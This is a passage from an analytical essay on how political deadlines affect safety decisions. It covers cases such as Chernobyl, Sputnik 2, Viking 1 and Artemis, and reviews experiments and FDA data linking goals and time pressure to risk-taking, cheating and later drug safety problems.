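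The letter was not alarming. When engineers at Ignalina lowered the 24 emergency rods together, the effect was only 3 per cent of the amount needed for a runaway reaction. It disappeared when they dropped all the rods at once, including those already partly lowered. The institute explained that the effect would occur only if rods moved from the very top while the reaction was concentrated in the lower part of the reactor. It called this "a known phenomenon" and proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 rods (Unit 4 had 211 rods in total).

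The Kurchatov Institute was more worried, and warned that an emergency shutdown after a reduction to half power might increase the reaction. It added that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and limiting the number that operators could fully raise until the new ones were ready. Nobody introduced either measure before the accident. According to the IAEA, many people apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The designers and scientific managers had accepted the hazard, but the operators did not recognise it because nobody had explained it to them.

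The discovery came a few weeks before the end of the plan year, so the deadline may have discouraged people from stopping either reactor to investigate. But it cannot explain why they did nothing for the next two years. The heads of Kursk and Smolensk, who were also on the mailing list, did not impose the limit either, although they had no start-up deadline that winter. The designers had known of the problem even longer. According to Shteynberg's commission, they proposed counteracting the effect by inserting short rods from below in February 1977, more than two years before construction of unit 4 began. This seems to conflict with the IAEA advisers' statement that the effect was first identified in 1983, though the engineers may have predicted it before they measured it.

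A temporary remedy was also fairly simple. Within a month and a half of the disaster, officials announced changes that included resetting the upper stops to keep every rod except the short ones at least 1.2 metres inside the reactor.

### The night of 25–26 April 1986

Another plan deadline may have influenced events on the day of the test. At 2 p.m. on 25 April, with unit 4 already at half power, the controller of the Kyiv electricity grid asked the plant to postpone the test. WISE International suggests that the grid needed the electricity to meet April's production target. The chronology that the IAEA reprinted records the request but gives no reason. Grid controllers have to match supply to demand every day, so the April target is only one possible explanation.

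The delay lasted just over nine hours and made the test harder. Running at half power let xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, build up in the reactor. The delay also pushed the test into the night shift, which had fewer experienced operators and had not been prepared for it. Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods to raise it again, but reached only 200 MW of heat instead of the planned 700.

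The operators at Chernobyl could have cancelled the test, but the reactor was about to close for maintenance, and they would probably have had to wait for the next shutdown to try again. This gave them a reason to continue, though habit may have mattered more. Kazachkov, an operator who had worked an earlier shift that day, later said that they had often had fewer rods in the reactor than the rules required, "and nothing ever happened". This closely resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

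The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods started to move down. Within three seconds, alarms showed that the power was rising much too fast, and the reactor was soon destroyed. The IAEA advisers thought the falling rods had probably been decisive, although they could not be certain what started the surge.

### Older causes of the accident

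In 1986 the Soviet government blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted its account. In 1992 the advisers emphasized the reactor's design much more, after learning of the flaw in the control rods and finding that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rules. They still thought the operators had been wrong to change the test on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, went further in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the reactor should have conformed to its design norms.

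The reactor's response to steam came from its design, not from the 1983 plan, and Unit 4 would have had the same design if it had opened a year later. The designers accepted that steam would speed up the reaction once the fuel was partly used, because they wanted to get as much energy as possible from each load. Measurements at other plants had shown since the 1970s how strong this effect could become.

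An earlier plan may have had more influence. In 1967 engineers compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl and ranked the type eventually built last on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, but in June 1969 they switched to the type that was built because its equipment was easier to obtain. The plan still required electricity from the site by 1974. Shteynberg's commission does not say that the ministries were thinking of this date, but with more time they could have waited for equipment for a different reactor.

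## Political dates that were met safely or given up

Most of the deadlines discussed so far came before a fatal accident. The projects in this section also had political dates, but no cosmonaut or astronaut has died on any of their flights. A dog died on one. These projects can help explain how people meet a date without a disaster, or why they give one up. But they cannot give an accident rate, because they are few and were chosen for their outcome. Even if four projects drawn at random had all avoided a fatal accident, the true rate could be as high as 53 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05.

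### Sputnik 2 and the fortieth anniversary

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. Khrushchev quickly saw its propaganda value and bypassed the chain of command to ask Korolev what else his bureau could launch, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Sputnik 2*. The next satellite would carry a dog and mark the fortieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Anatoly Zak, who runs RussianSpaceWeb, dates the official decision to 10 or 12 October, depending on the source. Sputnik 2 lifted off on 3 November, so Korolev's team had little more than three weeks.

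A larger satellite, which later became Sputnik 3, was not ready. SpaceNews (2007) reports that the team cut steps in the design of Sputnik 2 and reused existing equipment. Chertok, quoted by RussianSpaceWeb, wrote that they built it "without preliminary design, or any kind of design". Workers made most of the parts from sketches, with engineers beside them on the factory floor, and only three parts had blueprints. The team built the mock-up and the flight model at the same time, so they had little chance to learn from one before finishing the other.

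The dog, Laika, was certain to die, because the satellite had no way of bringing her back. Soviet officials let the public believe for decades that she had survived several days. In 2002 the Russian scientist Dimitri Malashenkov disclosed that she had died within hours, after her cabin overheated. The deadline may well explain why she died so soon, as the engineers had very little time to test the cooling, but it does not explain why she died in space, since no country recovered anything from orbit until 1960.

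A failure would have done the people in charge little harm, because the satellite had no human crew and the government could keep a failed launch secret. In the worked model, the loss from an accident, L, was small, so it made sense to stop testing early. The same habits would have been much more dangerous on a crewed flight. Success may also have taught Soviet leaders that engineers could meet such a deadline, although the engineers had met this one partly by launching a satellite that did not have to return.

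### The plan to send cosmonauts around the Moon in 1967

On 4 February 1967 the Soviet government declared a crewed flight around the Moon a task of "state importance" and set it for between June and October, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The spacecraft, the 7K-L1, was a Soyuz without its orbital module, which engineers had removed to save weight, according to NASA. A Proton rocket would send two cosmonauts around the Moon without landing on it, then back to Earth.

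Mishin prepared a new schedule on 5 May, eleven days after Komarov died on Soyuz 1. It called for four uncrewed flights between mid-June and early August. RussianSpaceWeb reports that if all four went well, cosmonauts could fly as early as 15 August and no later than 7 November, the revolution's fiftieth anniversary.

The first of the four spacecraft was launched on 28 September, more than three months late, and the launch failed. According to Kamanin's account, cited by RussianSpaceWeb, Ustinov told a meeting on 7 October that the failure had set the project back two or three months. No crew could now fly in 1967. In mid-November an expert commission concluded that the spacecraft still needed four to six uncrewed flights before it could carry anyone. The next launch, on 22 November, also failed.

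The project had effectively missed the anniversary before the September failure. Mishin's schedule left 59 days between the first uncrewed flight and the first crewed one, so even a perfect flight on 28 September would have led to a crewed flight on about 26 November. Officials could have met the date only by dropping some of the uncrewed flights, but the commission asked for at least as many as Mishin had planned in May. This fits the rational trade-off, in which people who have missed a date complete their tests.

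The same bureau put Komarov on Soyuz 1 after three failed tests but kept cosmonauts off the 7K-L1, and this difference is harder to explain. Komarov's death had probably made everyone more careful. The majority had argued in February that a pilot could deal with the faults on Soyuz, and nobody could say that of a failing rocket. By the time officials had to decide, they could no longer meet the anniversary, so they had less to gain from the risk.

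The Soviets remained cautious even when the Americans were close behind them. In September 1968 an uncrewed 7K-L1, named Zond 5, carried tortoises around the Moon and came down in the Indian Ocean. According to NASA, the flight raised concern in the United States that the next Zond would carry cosmonauts. Zond 6 flew without a crew in November, lost its cabin air on the way home and crashed, which would have killed anyone aboard. Apollo 8 reached the Moon a month later.

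### Viking 1 and the American bicentennial

NASA planned to land a robot, Viking 1, on Mars on 4 July 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. Time (1976) called the plan a "Bicentennial spectacular". The lander travelled to Mars attached to an orbiter, which photographed the proposed site before the two separated. Project staff had been working since at least 1974 on a procedure for checking the site from orbit and formally deciding whether to go ahead.

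NASA's *Viking Mission Status Report* (1976) announced on 27 June that the Mars landing would be delayed beyond 4 July. The orbiter's photographs showed a rougher and more cratered surface than earlier pictures had, and officials wanted to study an area to the north-west. They did not name a new date because it would depend on what they found.

The new evidence was hard to interpret. The best photographs could not show anything much smaller than 50 metres across, and a far smaller rock could wreck the lander. Radar signals from Earth responded to roughness on a scale of a few centimetres, but scientists argued about what they meant. Areas that looked smooth in the photographs looked rough on radar, and vice versa. The project manager eventually accepted a site, and Viking 1 landed safely on 20 July. Its cameras showed a boulder about two metres wide about eight metres away. The delay had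 probably reduced the hazard, but the team was also lucky.

The 16-day delay made NASA miss a holiday celebration but had few other consequences. The spacecraft could safely stay in orbit while people looked for a better site. They could not search indefinitely, because a second spacecraft, Viking 2, was on its way. *Exploration of the Red Planet 1958-1978* (Ezell and Ezell, 1984) reproduces a picture that Viking 2 took in early August as it approached Mars. The eventual landing date happened to be the seventh anniversary of the first Moon landing, which shows how easily a date can look political by coincidence.

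### The Artemis landing promised for 2024

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence announced that American astronauts would return to the Moon within five years. NASA had been aiming for 2028. The programme became known as Artemis, and 2024 was still the goal when NASA chose SpaceX in 2021 to build the lander. Few people thought that date realistic, according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*, and it then slipped year by year back to 2028.

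NASA first moved the date in November 2021. Its administrator was then Bill Nelson, who as a congressman had flown on the last shuttle mission before Challenger. He said the 2024 target had not been based on what was technically feasible, and he also blamed the delay on a lawsuit over the lander contract and a lack of money from Congress.

Abandoning the 2024 landing date is only weak evidence that NASA puts safety before dates. Nobody had to choose between meeting the date and landing safely, because there was no lander to fly. The president who set the date had also left office, so his successor lost little by giving it up.

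### Flying the old heat shield on Artemis II

The first crewed Artemis flight involved a more serious choice. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken off its heat shield in many places instead of burning away gradually. In December 2024 NASA explained that the material, Avcoat, had not been permeable enough. OKDiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) ("From 103 to 9") describes how hot gas built up inside it until the outer layer cracked. This happened mainly because the capsule had made a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and entering again.

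NASA had already built a similar shield for Artemis II. It kept the shield but shortened the path between entry and splashdown, so that the material would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the cracks. This was an accepted hazard, because everyone involved knew of the fault. Replacing the shield would presumably have delayed the flight and every later one, but it is unclear how much this influenced the decision.

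The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, was slow to endorse the plan. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), quoted by Leonard David of Space.com, the panel wrote that it had not yet reviewed the engineering details. A year later it had "confidence in NASA's disciplined handling of known technical risks".

NASA also delayed Artemis II because of an unrelated fault. It had hoped to launch on 6 March 2026, but moved the rocket back to its assembly building after trouble with the flow of helium in the upper stage. The mission took four astronauts around the Moon in April. NASA (2026) then examined the heat shield and counted nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

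The count of damaged places is better evidence that the decision was sound than the safe return, because it measures how much the fault had shrunk, and engineers had predicted the improvement from their explanation of the cause. A safe return alone would have been poor evidence, since the shuttle also returned safely from early flights with eroded O-rings. Shuttle managers had no such explanation for the foam when they kept flying. Still, this was one flight, and NASA had not tried the new path with an empty capsule first. NASA has given the Artemis III capsule a more permeable shield.

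### The landing planned for 2028

NASA's current goal for a Moon landing is as political as the one for 2024. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, is determined to land astronauts before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own.

In February 2026 the safety panel called the plan for Artemis III, then the landing mission, "high risk". It objected to how many things NASA would be doing for the first time on one flight, including refuelling the lander in space and docking it with the crew capsule in lunar orbit. Within days Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. He told NASA's press office that the agency had already been "on the path to implementing change", so the panel's objection may not have been the only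 reason for the decision.

Adding a test flight while keeping the landing in 2028 makes the mission safer but leaves less time to absorb delays. By September the test was about 90 days behind schedule, according to an internal memo from Isaacman described in FOX 35's *NASA workforce memo details Artemis III launch delays* (2026). The memo's best case was a launch in the summer of 2027, with up to two landing attempts in 2028. Blue Origin, which is building a second lander, had lost its Florida launch site in May when a rocket exploded during a ground test.

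On 22 October the panel announced that it would ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV as well. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, called the timeline a challenge and said the panel had been told to expect 22 launches to fuel SpaceX's lander. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put the number at six to eight. NASA requires the company to land once without a crew and restart the engine, but not to show that the lander can take off and return to lunar orbit. NASA seems to have given up that test to meet the date, though it may instead have wanted to keep the contract cheap, and Smith gives no reason.

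Isaacman answered critics of the schedule the next day, saying "We will not delude ourselves" that more time and less flying make the work safer, as quoted in KSL's *'The most complicated launch campaign ever'* (2026). His argument has some merit, because crews and engineers lose practice during long gaps. The panel also wants regular flights, but it disagrees with him about how much NASA should attempt on each one. NASA (2026) confirmed on 23 October that it still intends to test the landers in 2027 and land in 2028.

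### Conditions for postponement

The table compares the decisions that people have already made.

| Case | Who could postpone | What waiting cost | When the hazard became visible | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 2 | Khrushchev | The anniversary | Before launch, in the case of the dog | Close: the United States launched a satellite three months later | Date met |
| Flight around the Moon, 1967 | Soviet leaders, with expert advice | The anniversary, then possibly the race | After failed launches with no crew | Distant in 1967, close by late 1968 | Date missed, no crew flown |
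| Viking 1 | NASA | A holiday landing | In orbit, a week before the date | None | 16-day delay |
| Artemis landing, 2024 | NASA and the White House | Little, after a change of president | Before anyone had built a lander | China, but not close | Date given up |
| Artemis II heat shield | NASA | Delay to this flight and later ones | After a flight with no crew | China | Old shield, safer path |

The timing of the discovery seems to matter a great deal. NASA saw the rough ground on Mars while it could still leave the lander attached to the orbiter. The worst faults on the R-16 appeared after the crew had fuelled it and broken its membranes, when waiting would have meant losing the missile. An uncrewed flight also gives managers a chance to stop, if it tests the part that later fails.

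Close competition did not always make people reckless. In late 1968 the Soviet Union held back its cosmonauts while NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon, although each knew about the other's program. Apollo 7 had just met all its objectives, while the latest Soviet test flight, Zond 6, had crashed.

It is harder to judge how much the consequences of delay mattered. Viking's managers gave up their date when waiting would do little harm, but they had no astronauts to protect, so they might have accepted more risk than the managers of a crewed flight. The cases differ in too many ways to separate the effects of these conditions.

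Artemis IV has fewer of the advantages that made Viking easy to delay. If NASA waited past January 2029, Isaacman would miss the date he has promised, and China could land first. Having two landers helps. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA can wait for the test results before choosing one. But unless the uncrewed test includes a take-off from the Moon, a fault in the ascent might first appear with astronauts on the surface, when it would be too late to postpone the mission.

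## Experiments on goals, deadlines and risk-taking

Unlike historians, experimenters can compare people who have a target or a time limit with similar people who don't. They have mostly studied demanding goals, such as a student having to make nine words in a minute, and hurried choices, such as a student having four seconds to choose between two gambles. Neither is quite the same as a political deadline. Engineers building a rocket for an anniversary usually have months of work ahead and enough time to think about most decisions, but they or their superiors lose something if the rocket isn't ready on the day.

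### False reports of success

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether people would lie about reaching a goal. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. They told some to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words a round, which only about one person in ten had managed in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they met it.

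Afterwards the students had at least 25 minutes to check their own work, and they reported whether they had made nine words in each round. They handed in their reports separately from their workbooks, so cheating seemed impossible to detect. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, which let the researchers match reports to workbooks without learning anyone's name.

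| | Told to do their best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Students with a goal lied more often, especially when they had narrowly missed it. They had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they reported falsely, compared with 5.00 in the rounds where they admitted falling short. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless students should also have failed to claim rounds in which they had made nine words, and those with goals did this much less often. Most students never made a false claim, even when they could earn money by doing so.

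The effect of a goal without payment is less certain than it appears in the table. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction, and the gap between 10.5 and 22.7 per cent was barely significant (p = 0.048). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The gap between the two groups with goals could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the money made a difference.

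If goals without payment do have this effect, it supports the theory that people feel a missed goal as a loss. But the students endangered nobody by lying. What they did is more like a Soviet acceptance commission signing off on a plant with one test left to do than like officials deciding to launch. The researchers also expected the effect to be weaker where others can check the work and hold someone responsible.

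### Neglected work and riskier choices

People can also reach a goal by neglecting whatever it leaves out. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment by Staw and Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph for a brochure promoting a business college. The paragraph contained grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a specific goal of correcting either the grammar or the content. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts roughly the same kind of neglect from a builder who earns a bonus for speed.

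Adding a second goal for the neglected work may not protect it. In another experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues cite, Gilliland and Landis asked people to select stocks and gave them goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, the participants sacrificed quality. A programme director who demands both an early launch and thorough testing might similarly end up with less thorough testing.

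Larrick, Heath and Wu had proposed that goals act as reference points, and in a 2009 paper they tested whether goals make people take more risks. According to a summary by Ordóñez and colleagues, people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with vague or easier ones. In negotiations, those with goals made larger demands, which left less value for the two sides to share. The summary does not report the size of these effects.

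A simpler explanation is that a risky option may be the only way to reach the target. Suppose someone needs €15 and can choose between a certain €10 and an even chance of €20 or nothing. The safe option is useless to them, so they should gamble however they feel about losses. In *You can't always get what you want*, 115 young men and women switched from safe to risky options when their need was high and the safe ones were unlikely to meet it. A team that cannot finish its tests before the anniversary is in a similar position. Both the rational trade-off and the reference-point theory predict that it will be tempted to launch, so a preference for the gamble does little to show which theory is right.

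People seem to be more careful when they can choose their own goals. *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023) analysed the choices of 20,133 employees at 18 large firms, who took part in a programme with $9.4 million in rewards. It paid employees only if they fully reached a goal they had picked. Nearly half chose lower goals than the researchers' model predicted, which left them more room for a bad month. James Webb similarly negotiated a later date for NASA's Moon landing, while the teams behind Sputnik 2 and the R-16 had much less say in their deadlines.

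### Students in a hurry

The best-known experiment on haste tested whether people would stop to help a stranger. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a man beaten by robbers, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

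Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some kind of help, compared with 45 per cent of those the assistant sent straight over and 10 per cent of those who were late. Preparing to speak about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. On several occasions a student on his way to give that talk stepped over the man.

Darley and Batson analysed only 40 students. The percentages imply that 5 of 8 helped in the unhurried group, 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 in the late group. The middle group was so large because of a mistake in assigning students to groups. If two more of the unhurried students had walked past, their rate would have fallen from 63 to 38 per cent. With only ten students in the late group, the true rate could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The experiment makes it likely that hurry reduced helping, but it gives a poor estimate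 of the size of the effect.

Interviews after the experiment are more useful for understanding deadlines. Almost all the hurried students recalled that the man might have needed help, but many had not thought so as they walked past. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had seen the problem and decided to go on. In the terms used for the rockets and reactors, the man's condition was an unrecognised hazard for some students and an accepted one for others. A historian with only the records of a hurried decision would find it hard to tell whether people had failed to recognise a hazard or had accepted it.

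Darley and Batson thought that the students who knowingly passed the man were torn between helping him and helping the assistant in the next building, who was relying on them. Many engineers under a deadline plausibly face a similar conflict, and may keep going out of loyalty to colleagues rather than fear of punishment. But the students had only moments to decide and could not ask anyone for more time, whereas the R-16 crew worked on a leaking missile for a day and had a commission that could have stopped the launch.

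### A few seconds to choose

Research on very short decision times does not show a general rise in risk-taking. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus fugit*, found that time pressure made people more cautious about some gambles and bolder about others. In one experiment, described in detail in a 2011 version of the paper, they gave 176 students in Amsterdam choices between pairs of gambles. About half of the students had four seconds for most choices, and the others had a minute. Those with a minute typically took about six seconds, roughly two seconds more than the shorter limit allowed.

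When the students could only win money, time pressure made little difference. They chose a certain gain over a gamble worth the same on average 74 per cent of the time without pressure and 72 per cent with it. When they could only lose money, time pressure made them more cautious. They chose a certain loss over an equivalent gamble 47 per cent of the time without pressure and 60 per cent with it. This does not fit the idea that people gamble when facing a loss and gamble more when rushed.

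The results were different when only one of the two options offered any chance of a gain. In one such choice, the first option was a 40 per cent chance of losing €14 and a 60 per cent chance of losing €5, and the second was an 80 per cent chance of losing €14 and a 20 per cent chance of winning €4. The second was worse by €1.80 on average, but only it offered a chance of avoiding a loss. Time pressure made students about 25 percentage points more likely to choose options like the second. It also made them about 17 points more likely to turn down a gamble that included a possible loss when the other option guaranteed a gain.

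Kocher and colleagues suggested that people in a hurry concentrate on the chance of at least breaking even. The effect on a launch decision would depend on what the managers count as breaking even. Haste could push them towards a risky launch if they care most about meeting the date, or towards waiting if they care most about bringing the crew home. The predictions of March and Shapira's theory also depend on which goal the managers have in mind.

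Half of the students could also see the average value of each gamble, and they made fewer choices that were worse on average than the other students did, with or without time pressure. Giving managers a clear estimate of the risk might therefore help, even late at night. But the estimate has to be right, and the one NASA's safety office made of the risk from the shuttle's foam was wrong.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) made every second of thinking cost money. Their model predicted that people would choose faster and less consistently as time became more expensive. The charge per second resembles the steady cost of delay, *c*, in the worked model, whereas a political deadline adds a one-time penalty, *S*, for missing a particular day. An experiment that varied both *c* and *S* could show whether the date itself matters or only the cost of delay.

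### Near misses that look like successes

People can come to see a fault as harmless even without a deadline. A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but, by luck, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even if the calculated risk is unchanged. In one of their experiments, participants read data on past failures, but only some read an extra paragraph about near misses. This design lets researchers separate the effect of a near miss from the effect of everything else managers know about a project.

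In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended this work to hurricanes and to an oil rig in the path of a storm. They wanted to explain why some near misses make people complacent while others prompt them to act. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions.

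Real evacuations do not always follow this pattern. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and struck North Carolina instead. The researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people less willing to leave when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year.

People can reasonably worry a little less about a hazard after it causes no harm. Suppose engineers think a newly discovered fault destroys either one flight in ten or one in a hundred, and consider the two rates equally likely. They would put the risk on the next flight at 5.5 per cent. After five flights without harm, the lower rate is more plausible than before, and their estimate should fall to about 4.4 per cent. Managers would then be right to worry slightly less, but wrong to treat the fault as harmless.

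Near-miss experiments support Vaughan's account of how shuttle managers came to accept damaged O-rings. They do not show that a launch schedule sped up the process, as Feynman believed, because they tested the effect of a lucky escape, not of a deadline. Working on a prominent project may even help people notice near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research on anomalies in NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency was more likely to recognise a near miss when its leaders stressed the importance of both the project and safety. Leaders who set a political deadline usually stress the project's importance, but do not always stress safety.

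### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez and colleagues argued that managers set goals far too freely and that researchers had largely ignored the harm. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009), accusing the critics of relying on anecdotes. The two psychologists had spent decades studying the benefits of goals and had reviewed nearly 400 studies of them by 1990. A few months later, the critics quoted and answered their main points in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

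The critics replied that they had also cited experiments, and that anecdotes can suggest questions to test in experiments. That is a fair defence, but many of their examples, such as Enron, a failed bank and a fatal expedition on Everest, were chosen because they had ended badly.

One of the cases Ordóñez and colleagues describe involved a real deadline. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was on sale in 1970. They say that managers signed off on safety checks nobody had performed, and that the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire in a collision. Even if these goals caused the safety failures, the case cannot show whether the deadline mattered more than the weight or price limits.

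The two sides disagreed less about cheating than their tone suggests. Locke and Latham accepted the 2004 word-puzzle experiment but asked whether its finding was typical. Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it was not, and said this was because researchers seldom gave participants an opportunity to cheat. If so, the hundreds of studies that found benefits from goals don't show how often goals cause cheating.

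Locke and Latham also complained that the critics had reported no new research, and said they themselves had been among the first to warn of the dangers of goals. The critics answered that the journal existed to explain research to non-experts. They acknowledged the earlier warnings, which they had cited, but thought Locke and Latham had treated the problems as minor and proposed mostly untested remedies.

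In practice, the dispute was about when managers should use goals at all. Locke and Latham read the critics as recommending goals only in the narrowest circumstances. The critics replied that they had advised caution and had attributed the stronger view to two other authors, but added that the stronger view might be true. Latham and Locke responded again in August 2009 with *Science and Ethics*. Years later, *Motivated to disengage*, a study of goals and unethical behaviour, still described research on the dark side of performance goals as "nascent".

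In a 2006 review quoted in *Goals Gone Wild*, Locke and Latham claimed that harder goals improve performance as long as people are committed to them, able to reach them and free of conflicting goals. Neither side of the debate was writing mainly about hazardous technology, but the last condition matters a great deal there. A launch team with a fixed date has a conflicting goal whenever another week of testing would make the rocket safer. The evidence that goals improve performance is therefore not good evidence that a political deadline will make such a project run better.

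### How far the results apply to political deadlines

Of these treatments, a demanding goal most resembles a political deadline, because someone else usually sets it and a near miss counts as a failure. A time limit of a few seconds resembles at most the last moments of a countdown, since even on the night before the Challenger launch, managers and engineers argued for hours. The seminary students' situation was somewhere in between, because someone was waiting for them but they had no project to finish.

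These experiments also leave out much of what people do under a long deadline. A team with a year to work can use up its schedule slack on early problems, simplify the design or ask for a later date. It can choose which tests to drop, though it may have to persuade an inspector to agree. People solving a one-minute word puzzle can do none of this. A deadline also has little chance to help them, because they have no suppliers to coordinate and no design to freeze.

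Small stakes are also a problem. In the worked model, the decision depends on the ratio of the penalty for missing the date to the loss from an accident. Researchers could reproduce that ratio with a few euros, but a small chance of killing someone is much harder to reproduce. In the Amsterdam experiment, the largest possible loss was €20 and no loss had a probability below 10 per cent. The students also risked only their own money, while the people who choose a launch date often put others in danger.

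A better test would give teams several months to build a machine, assign a fixed date to half of them at random, and count the safety tests they skip. Counting skipped tests would be more informative than waiting for rare failures, but the experiment would still have to be large. Suppose 90 per cent of teams without a date would complete every test, and a date would reduce this to 70 per cent. The researchers would need about 62 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Paying 124 teams for months of work would cost far more than paying students for an hour, and the teams would still know that nobody would die if their machine failed.

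## Statistical studies of deadlines and safety

Regulators and factory managers make thousands of decisions that historians are unlikely to reconstruct individually. Researchers can compare those made close to a date that matters to the people involved with those made at other times. Unlike the experiments, these studies cover decisions at work that can injure or kill someone. However, the dates were not assigned at random, so something other than the deadline may explain a difference between the two groups. A drug approved just before a deadline may have been hard to judge from the start, and a busy factory may have more injuries even without pressure to meet shareholders' expectations.

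### Drug approvals just before a review deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs, reduced to 10 in 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress …*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, although the fees also paid for more staff.

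In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer sample. It explains that the FDA had to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten, so the deadline governed almost all of its reviews. This made it more like a commitment to a completion rate than an anniversary. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the target.

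The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA decisions. Carpenter and colleagues analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. In its sixth month of review, a priority drug was about 17 times as likely to be approved under the six-month limit as before the limits existed. The ratio was about two in the fourth month, 11 in the seventh and about one and a half in the eighth, so the surge in approvals continued slightly past the deadline. When the limit for other drugs fell from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

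The researchers tested whether the rush made drugs less safe by studying 337 drugs submitted after the limits came in. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

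| What happened to the drug later | Ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs only) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

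Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is very imprecise. The increase in the odds could be as small as 50 per cent.

The two groups may also have contained different kinds of drug. Reviewers can approve easy cases early, which leaves the difficult ones for near the deadline. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably the most difficult, so the bias could go either way. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on their known characteristics, and separately compared the approvals near the deadline with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported the main result, but neither can account for unrecorded differences.

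The study also offers some evidence of what reviewers gave up. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. So at least some reviewers knew of the hazard in general terms. Drugs reviewed under the time limits were significantly less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside experts. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also seemed less likely than other drugs to have gone before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

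The FDA could also meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, which sends the work back to the company. The sample contains only approved drugs, so it cannot show how often reviewers chose this safer option.

### The December surge

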